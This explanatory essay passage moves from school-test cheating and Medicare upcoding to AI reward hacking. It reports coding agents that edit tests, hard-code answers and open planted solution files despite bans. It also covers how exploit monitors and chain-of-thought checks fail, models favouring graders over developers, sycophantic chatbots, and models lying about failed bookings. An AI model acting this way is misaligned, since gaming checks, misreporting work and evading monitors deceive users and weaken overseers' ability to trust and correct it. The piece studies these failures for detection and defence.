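Luck is even harder to accept as an explanation for the suspicious classrooms without large gains. Their gains had been roughly average, yet they lost 8.8 points in reading and 10.5 in math. Jacob and Levitt had predicted this because they theorized that some bad teachers cheat to hide how little their students have learned. Checking only for large gains would have missed these classrooms.

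The math results are less clear. Even after the retest, the most suspicious classrooms had gained 19.3 points, compared with a district average of 16.9. Classrooms were selected without the following year's scores, so the selection favored large gains whether or not they were real and probably included some good teachers. The district also retested classrooms on all three math sections even if only one looked suspicious.

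The retest also showed which answer patterns were most informative. Classrooms in the top 1 percent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than classrooms below the top 10 percent. The difference was only about 4 points for identical blocks of answers, even though these look more incriminating. The original method weighted both measures equally, and Jacob and Levitt could correct this only because the retest gave them an independent outcome to predict.

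In 29 classrooms, scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning. The district investigated and began disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff. According to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, preliminary results for 2003 suggested that cheating had declined. That would fit an agent that responds to the risk of punishment, though other things may also have changed.

### Teaching to the test

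The retest was a version of the same exam, so it could not detect gains from drilling students in the kinds of questions on that exam. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, looked for this form of causal divergence by comparing the Iowa test with a state exam that had no penalties attached. Iowa scores rose sharply after the new policy, but state exam scores showed no comparable jump.

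The results on individual questions fit this explanation. In math, the share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes, and by 4.3 points on problem-solving. Jacob reports that cheating could explain very little of the total rise. The retest therefore confirmed a diagnosis for certain classrooms, but not for the district's overall gains.

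In *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next), Jacob discusses weaknesses in the comparison between exams. The state exam seemed to put more weight on problem-solving, and students may have tried less hard on it once only the Iowa test counted. Better computation is also real learning, so whether the gain counts as divergence depends on what the district wanted students to learn.

### Ranking agents without knowing the truth

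US Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, pays private insurers more for members with certain diagnoses. This encourages insurers to report illnesses that members don't have, a practice known as upcoding. A high rate of diagnoses doesn't prove upcoding, since an insurer's members may really be sicker. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to rank insurers by how strongly they exaggerate, without knowing which members are really ill.

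In their model, an insurer weighs the extra payment for reporting more illness against a cost that rises with the exaggeration. The cost is proportional to a number λ, so insurers with a low λ exaggerate more. Suppose the true rate of a disease is d*, the payment equals the reported rate, and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then does best by reporting d* + 1/(2λ).

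In an example from Chang and colleagues, insurer A has a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5 percent, so it reports 10 percent. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12 percent, so it reports 13.7 percent. A exaggerates three times as much as B, even though B reports more illness. Nobody can calculate λ from A's reports alone, because the 10 percent could be entirely true, entirely invented or anything in between.

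If A reported on B's members, it would report 17 percent, compared with B's 13.7. The true rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the insurers and shows that A exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the insurer as a cause, like a treatment in a medical trial. They estimate how the same people's reported diagnoses would change under another insurer by using data on similar people who have that insurer.

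The method requires several assumptions:

- Insurers face the same payments and the same costs, apart from λ. Payments rise with the reported rate, but not at an increasing rate, while the cost of exaggerating rises ever more steeply.
- The data include everything that affects both a person's diagnoses and their choice of insurer.
- Every kind of person could be with any of the insurers.
- Gaming explains all remaining differences, so an insurer whose doctors find more real illness would look like a cheat.

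A ranking also has no zero point. If all insurers exaggerated equally, none would stand out.

In simulations with 20 agents, auditing the seven ranked worst caught an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 percent for a method that looks for outliers. The advantage disappeared when all agents served similar populations.

The test on real data was much weaker. Private insurers' claims were not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used diabetes diagnoses from 37,893 people whose care Medicare paid for directly, and treated each US state as an agent. They had no true ranking of the states, so they checked their own ranking against 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit care, a suspected cause of upcoding. But only one of the five was statistically significant, and with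 104 statistics, about five should be significant by chance.

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate false reports from real differences in health by using the fact that only real illnesses have health consequences. Suppose a disease raises the yearly death rate from 5 to 25 percent, but people whom one insurer reports as having it die at a rate only 15 points higher than its other members. About a quarter of those diagnoses are then probably false. The same reasoning applies to the vanishing gains in Chicago, because real learning affects the next year's score.

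As a check, Zapzalka and colleagues applied the method to diagnoses that don't affect payment and found no significant misreporting. They found significant misreporting at two of five insurers for a diagnosis that does affect payment. They estimated the true effect of each illness from people whose care Medicare pays for directly, assuming that nobody exaggerates diagnoses there. But Chang and colleagues had looked for upcoding in that same part of Medicare. An insurer that finds milder cases through better screening could also look dishonest, since fewer of those patients would die.

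### Who would escape detection

Before 2002, Chicago's school district focused its retests on the classrooms with the largest gains. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in ten years in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on the exam. The retests became more useful when suspect classrooms were chosen partly by their answers to individual questions, and when other classrooms were retested to measure how much scores fall without cheating.

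A careful cheat could still escape detection. When Jacob and Levitt simulated scattered corrections to three answers for a quarter of the students, they detected only 2 percent of cases. Their method is also unlikely to detect a teacher who gives students extra time. None of the four classrooms reported in anonymous tips looked suspicious enough for Jacob and Levitt to have chosen it for the retest, yet reading scores in those classrooms fell by 6.8 points. The method may have missed some real cheating in them, though four classrooms are too few to prove much.

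Gains from cheating can also last if the next year's teacher cheats for the same students. A secure retest would reveal the cheating, but only if the answer patterns or a tip led someone to choose that classroom.

Comparison with other agents also becomes less useful as cheating spreads, because the supposedly ordinary classrooms then include cheats.

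## Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from answer sheets and later scores. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, leaves a much fuller record that includes its commands, its changes to the code and often its reasoning. This record makes it easier to find out whether an agent cheated, but not necessarily why, because the same shortcut can have several causes.

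### One shortcut, four explanations

Most coding tasks come with a checker, usually a set of tests that run the program on a few inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a user asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, and the tests try 7, 8, 9 and 11. An agent can pass by writing a function that answers "prime" for 7 and 11 and "not prime" for everything else. It could also edit the tests or copy a solution left on the machine. In each case, passing the tests (the proxy) is no evidence that the agent wrote a working program (the goal).

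The agent may have been unable to solve the problem, and its best attempt passed only because the tests were weak. It may have misread the request, thinking that the user only wanted the tests to pass or that it was allowed to use any file it could open. It may have picked up the habit in training, where such shortcuts earned rewards. Or it may have known that the user would object and taken the shortcut anyway.

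These explanations predict different behavior. If the agent can't do the task, it should take the shortcut less often on easy tasks. If it misread the instructions, clearer ones should fix the problem. If it is acting out of habit, it should take the shortcut even where that gains nothing. If it is knowingly exploiting the tests, its behavior should depend on what it believes the checker rewards. The remedies also differ, since a better prompt won't help an agent that understood the old one. More than one explanation can apply, as when an agent fails to find an honest solution and then knowingly fakes one.

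### Hidden tests and impossible tasks

A simple check is to hold back some of the tests. The function above fails any hidden test that uses 13 as an input. But a genuine attempt at the task may also fail hidden tests because of a bug, so a gap between visible and hidden results shows only that the program is worse than its visible score suggests. Hidden tests also miss an agent that copied a correct solution, because the copy passes every test.

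*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong, for example 5 instead of 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description over the tests, so an honest agent scores zero however capable it is, and every pass counts as cheating.

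One of the benchmarks consists of repairs to real software projects. Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and the unrepaired program against the altered tests for each of these tasks, and discarded any task whose tests either version passed. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the remaining one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the other benchmark, which consists of short algorithm problems, it cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks.

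Inability to do the task can't explain much of this cheating, because a failed attempt will rarely pass a wrong test by accident. Agents also cheated more on software repairs that were easy in their original form.

Agents often pass the tests without doing the task because they misread their instructions. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on algorithm problems with conflicting tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the description and also pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and report any flawed test. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate was 1 percent, down from about 92 percent under the loosest. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt gives contradictory orders, and the agent has to disobey one of them, so a pass under that prompt is poor evidence of bad faith.

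Prompt wording mattered less for the software repairs, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks under a strict prompt, compared with 66 percent under a looser one. Letting the agent flag the task for a human and end the run helped much more. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Some of the cheating therefore came from the standard set-up, which gave agents feedback on failed attempts but no acceptable way to stop.

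Some cases are hard to excuse as misreadings. All the prompts forbade changing the tests, yet changing them accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting repairs. Other cases are unclear. One task asked for a database program to use new option names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the outdated name priority, citing compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

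Hiding the tests from agents brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases for the inputs they saw.

### A solution left within reach

An agent given an impossible task can't succeed honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead uses solvable tasks and gives the agent a way to cheat. It takes 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark and adds a folder called "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests. Software on the machine records every access to these files, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the agent opened them.

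Results published in August 2026 cover five models, each tested under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacks" | "Avoid using leaked information" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
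| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

For four of the models, most of the behavior disappeared once the instructions mentioned leaked information, as we would expect if the agents hadn't realized the files were off limits. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign to keep out, but the note only explains that the files are used to validate the tasks. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That looks more like a misjudgment about what was allowed than deceit.

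But an agent that knows it is doing wrong may also stop when a warning suggests that somebody is watching. A drop after a warning therefore can't separate a corrected misreading from caution. The behavior that survives a clear ban is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the folder in 16 percent of runs after an explicit instruction not to read it. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction covered reading the files but not running them, so it had evidently understood the wording. (Gemini's apparent increase after the general warning, from 48 to 60 percent, could be chance with fewer than 90 runs in each group.)

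The rates can understate cheating, because the recording misses any exploit that doesn't touch the planted files. They may also overstate it, because the software records that an agent opened a file but not whether it used the contents. An agent that searches every file for a word could therefore be counted as cheating.

Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which suggests that difficulty is part of the cause. But under the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Many agents seem to have opened the folder while exploring the machine, before they could have tried the honest solution and failed.

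Roth and colleagues also ran all of these models except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. The prompt has a large effect on that benchmark, so the increase over the 2025 rates may partly reflect different instructions. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. Of these four models, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench. A company therefore can't judge a model's honesty from its rate on a single benchmark and has to test the kind of shortcut that its own tasks offer.

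### Asking the model what the user wanted

An agent that misreads a request doesn't know what the user wants, so evaluators can check for misreading by asking it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, describes such a test in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but o3 planned instead to fetch the answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

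On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. In those cases the model may really have misread the task, for instance by taking it for a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. The question thus separates cases that have the same score. But recognizing a violation when asked doesn't prove that the model considered it while working, and the question itself may suggest that something was wrong.

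METR also changed the instructions on another task, running o3 20 times with each version. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs per prompt, METR could have missed a moderate effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed a drop as large as GPT-5's, from 92 to 1 percent. People paid to do METR's tasks, with a bonus for high scores, almost never cheated in comparable ways.

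A model that breaks an explicit ban is less likely to have misunderstood the task. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. This invalidated the test, but it wasn't misconduct because no instruction forbade it. In separate tests, Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway.

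Irregular calls this reward hacking. Given the ban, the model probably didn't just misread the task, but it may have been unable to comply, since a model may not be able to tell reliably whether it is recalling code or working it out. Irregular could check this by showing the model its own output and asking which parts it had memorized.

### Evidence of a habit

Scores in METR's evaluations didn't feed back into the models' training, so METR treats the cheating as something the models learned earlier, in training environments that resembled its tests.

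The agents' behavior in one group of runs looks especially like habit. They had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems, and in many runs they assumed that the answers were somewhere on the machine and wrote code to read them, although there were no answers there. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have taught the behavior, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. A mistaken belief about the task would produce the same behavior.

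Whether the model could see the scoring code also mattered. An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of METR's tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made exploits easier and may have prompted the model to think of them, though the second set was also harder and ran in different software.

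Settling the matter would require access to the training. After a security incident in 2026, METR called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior, The Decoder reported. An outside tester can only show that a model behaves as if it had such a habit.

### How well automated audits work

Companies run too many agents for people to read every record, so they use language models to look for exploits. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections) of 0.962 and flagged only 3.5 percent of clean examples.

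When exploits are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.7 percent of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, the rate for o3 on METR's easier set, and a detector catches 90 percent of the exploits. It finds 63 of the 70, but at a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent it also flags about 350 clean runs. Somebody has to review all of the roughly 410 flagged runs, and only about 15 percent of them contain an exploit.

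The detectors also did worse on the records that matter most, the two datasets of long runs in which an agent used tools over many steps. Four strong detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these than on the other datasets, and the share of exploits they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause, because the datasets differ in many ways, including length, the type of exploit and how people labeled them. Similarly, the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on the short algorithm problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs.

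Extra training does not reliably improve detection. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell by 0.14. A detector trained on free-form answers did no better than chance on multiple-choice examples, and vice versa.

It is also difficult to estimate how many exploits all the methods miss. METR compared two ways of searching one set of runs. Checking unusually high scores found three exploits, and a language model monitor found four, including two of the same ones. If the two methods miss exploits independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. But exploits subtle enough to escape one method probably tend to escape the other, so the real number could be much higher.

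### Blanking out the reasoning

Detectors may rely on what an agent writes about its actions as well as on the actions themselves. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) summarizes results from Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of command-line runs that can be used to measure this reliance. Language model judges that could read the agent's messages caught 62 percent of exploits at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean runs. They caught 44 percent when the messages were blanked out and they could see only the commands and their output.

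The AUC fell much less, from 0.947 to 0.917. The judges could still rank most exploits above most clean runs, but fewer exploits scored high enough to pass a strict threshold. The comparison may overstate how much the reasoning helps. The agents' original prompts had told them to look for exploits. A language model had rewritten their messages to remove references to this, but Belenky and colleagues found that about a third of the rewritten records still contained some, which would help a judge that could read them.

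They also trained a small detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as a leading model. It caught 83 percent of exploits at the same false-alarm rate, but only 9 percent once they removed the agent's own words. A version trained without those words from the start caught 23 percent, mostly missing exploits whose commands looked like ordinary file browsing.

Terminal-Wrench also shows that a detector can correctly flag an exploit without identifying why the agent used it. The agents in its exploit runs were obeying a prompt that told them to find exploits, but the flag would be equally correct if they had acted out of habit or against their instructions. None of these audits tests for the difference, because their labels record only whether an exploit occurred.

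### An agent that acts on how it will be selected

An exploit alone doesn't establish adversarial divergence in the strict sense, where the agent uses its knowledge of the selection process to pursue an aim its operators don't share. The best evidence would be that the agent behaves differently when only its beliefs about the selection process change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tests whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then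 faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often in the second copy, and one that follows the grader should do so more often in the first.

They used saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
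|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the growth in the gap from 16 to 78 points. A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means can't explain it either, since both copies would then have broken the promise equally often. The levels themselves are less reliable, because the documents contained a great deal about honesty, which probably made both copies more honest.

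The same pattern appeared with preferences that have no moral weight, such as a preference for one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. During training, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence on the code, while the balance between users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the grader's preferences shifted the behavior of an open OpenAI model by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught it to exploit tests. Learning to exploit tests had evidently made the model follow the grader's preferences more closely in general.

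Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim. Either kind would follow the grader over its developers when the two conflict, so the experiment doesn't show the model's ultimate goal. The two kinds might behave very differently once nobody is grading them.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary evaluations at Apollo, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change future versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. This reasoning was unprompted, and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

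Training selects among behaviors, so this is literally knowledge of selection. But the model seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. The strict definition requires a conflicting aim, so these transcripts show an ability that an adversarial agent would need, but they don't show an adversarial agent. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals from correction. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

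The evidence for this behavior comes from reading rather than experiment. The method of contrasting beliefs could show how much the reasoning matters. One copy of GLM-5.3 could learn from documents that its answers to such tasks are used in training, and another that developers discard them. If the two copies then acted differently, their beliefs about training would be affecting their choices.

Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored, not to steal its answers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it could not fully explain its agents' behavior in two other incidents.

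### Recorded reasoning as evidence of intent

Much of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts. If that text accurately explains why the model acts, it is the most direct evidence of intent available. Unlike an answer to a later question, the model writes it without being asked to explain itself.

Some evidence supports trusting it. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for reasoning about exploits and had OpenAI run it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. METR then read the 15 records with the highest scores and 10 others chosen at random. The classifier had correctly identified reasoning about exploits, and that reasoning closely matched what the model openly described in its output.

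Researchers can get better evidence by changing the reasoning and observing whether the model's behavior changes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training o3 to reason about a rule against covert actions reduced their frequency from 13 to 0.4 percent. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added them, so the written reasoning affected what the model did, at least in that setting.

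The same result is a reason to doubt good behavior, because part of the improvement may have come from models that behaved well only when they suspected a test. OpenAI also acknowledges that its findings rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Some models cited the rule correctly and broke it anyway, and some of the reasoning gave ordinary words private meanings that readers couldn't interpret.

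A model can also act on a belief without writing it down. In evaluations by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Even if every mention came with such an action, about a quarter of the actions came in transcripts that never mentioned the grader. When the models did reason about the grader, that reasoning often didn't lead clearly to the final action, so the researchers measured changes in behavior instead.

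Training can make the record less trustworthy. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning reveals an exploit, they reward honest work, but they also reward exploits that the reasoning doesn't reveal. The record then becomes a proxy under optimization, like a reward model's score. METR recommends repairing the scoring code when a monitor finds an exploit, rather than punishing the model. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, visible misbehavior is becoming rarer in leading models, which could mean that they are better aligned or that they are better at doing what they think the grader rewards.

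Including the reasoning doesn't always help, even for detecting exploits. In tests by Quan and colleagues, removing it lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on one set of examples, but raised that of a much smaller Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849 on another. With only the reasoning and not the actions, both models scored much lower, at about 0.65.

If an agent writes that the user wouldn't want a shortcut and then takes it, misreading and simple inability are both unlikely explanations. We can infer little if the agent doesn't write this, especially when its developers have trained against such statements.

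A company can also test whether an agent's stated reason affects its behavior. Suppose an agent writes that special cases are safe because the grader looks only at the results. The company can run the task many times with a note that an engineer will read the code, and many times without it. If special cases are rarer with the note, the stated reason probably mattered. If they aren't, the agent may be acting from habit, or it may not believe the note. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training partly because a capable model may take a statement in the prompt for a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

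## A chatbot update that passed its held-out checks

Checking a proxy against a gold measure works only if the gold measure doesn't share the proxy's error. Experiments with synthetic gold reward models avoid this problem, but a company with real users can't. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in fixed tests and in a trial with users. The updated chatbot agreed with users so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

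### From training to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

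Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and general chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model at length said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

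The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

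The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a measure that caught the fault but gave it less weight than the approval figures.

### Two measures with the same error

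Suppose 100 users each describe a plan, and half of the plans are bad. The old version of a chatbot praises the good plans and criticizes the bad ones, while the new version praises them all. Users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of the replies that praise and 40 percent of those that criticize. The next day, 70 percent of the users who got praise come back, compared with 50 percent of those who got criticism.

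| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 60% | 80% |
| Users who return the next day | 60% | 70% |
| Sound advice | 100% | 50% |

If the company trains on thumbs-up ratings and keeps the return rate as its gold measure, the gold measure also shows an improvement. The return rate reflects a different behavior and can come from different users, so its random errors are independent of those in the ratings. But praise raises both measures. With 10,000 users per version, the rise in the return rate is about 15 standard errors, so collecting more data would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

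An expert who judged the advice itself could see the difference from only about 20 conversations with each version. The company could also split the ratings by type of plan. Thumbs-up ratings stay at 80 percent for good plans and rise from 40 to 80 percent for bad ones, so the whole gain comes from cases where praise is wrong. For both checks, somebody has to decide which plans are bad without relying on users' approval.

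OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the chatbot sycophantic when combined, because together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose the reward is a weighted average of the main signal, which gives 0.8 for criticizing a bad plan and 0.5 for praising it, and user approval, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. If approval has weight w, criticism scores 0.8 − 0.4w and praise scores 0.5 + 0.3w, so praise scores higher once w exceeds about 0.43. Starting from w = 0.2, two changes that each add 0.15 would be harmless separately but would together raise w to 0.5, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem.

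The A/B test was also no longer only a check once OpenAI used it to choose among versions. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares such a test to a step of reinforcement learning, because the company keeps a change if the user metrics improve and drops it otherwise. Even if no training signal had rewarded flattery, repeatedly choosing versions by how often users returned could have favored it.

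### Evaluators who passed more wrong answers

An experiment from the year before had suggested that human judgment is a poor gold measure for models trained on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated whether an answer is correct from whether a person with limited time approves it, and both from the automatic reward used in training, which imitates such a person.

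In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments and the other using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other task rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

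| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Carelessness is also an unlikely cause, because evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

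In the programming data, the evaluators shared errors. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with correctness and 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). A company that used a second evaluator to check the first would have seen much more agreement than the evaluators' accuracy justified.

### A replication that failed

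*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, first posted in December 2025) found serious problems in the training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models never received the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not assess whether its answers were correct. In reruns, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

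Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Arena votes using a newer model that reasoned before answering. They gave the full passages to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

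They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. The programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a much milder fault. The original evaluators did have the passages, so their mistakes remain good evidence that people can fail as a gold measure. But there is now much less reason to believe that ordinary training on annotators' judgments produces such misleading answers. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately to imitate realistic human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned this.

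The dispute matters for diagnosis because a model that can't reach the goal can raise its reward only through the proxy's errors. Before concluding that the reward is at fault, a company should check that the model had enough information to reach the goal.

Evidence from outside this experiment also supports the general pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that a model trained on feedback got the top satisfaction rating for more than 80 percent of its answers. In a simulated marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

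### Averages that hide the people harmed

The GPT-4o update used ratings from users. These differ from paid annotators' judgments because the model can often infer something about the user who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

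In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. In that case, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the updated model and the original.

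The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety data into the training improved some benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then began to talk users out of booking. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that such training can produce harmful behavior but doesn't measure how often it does.

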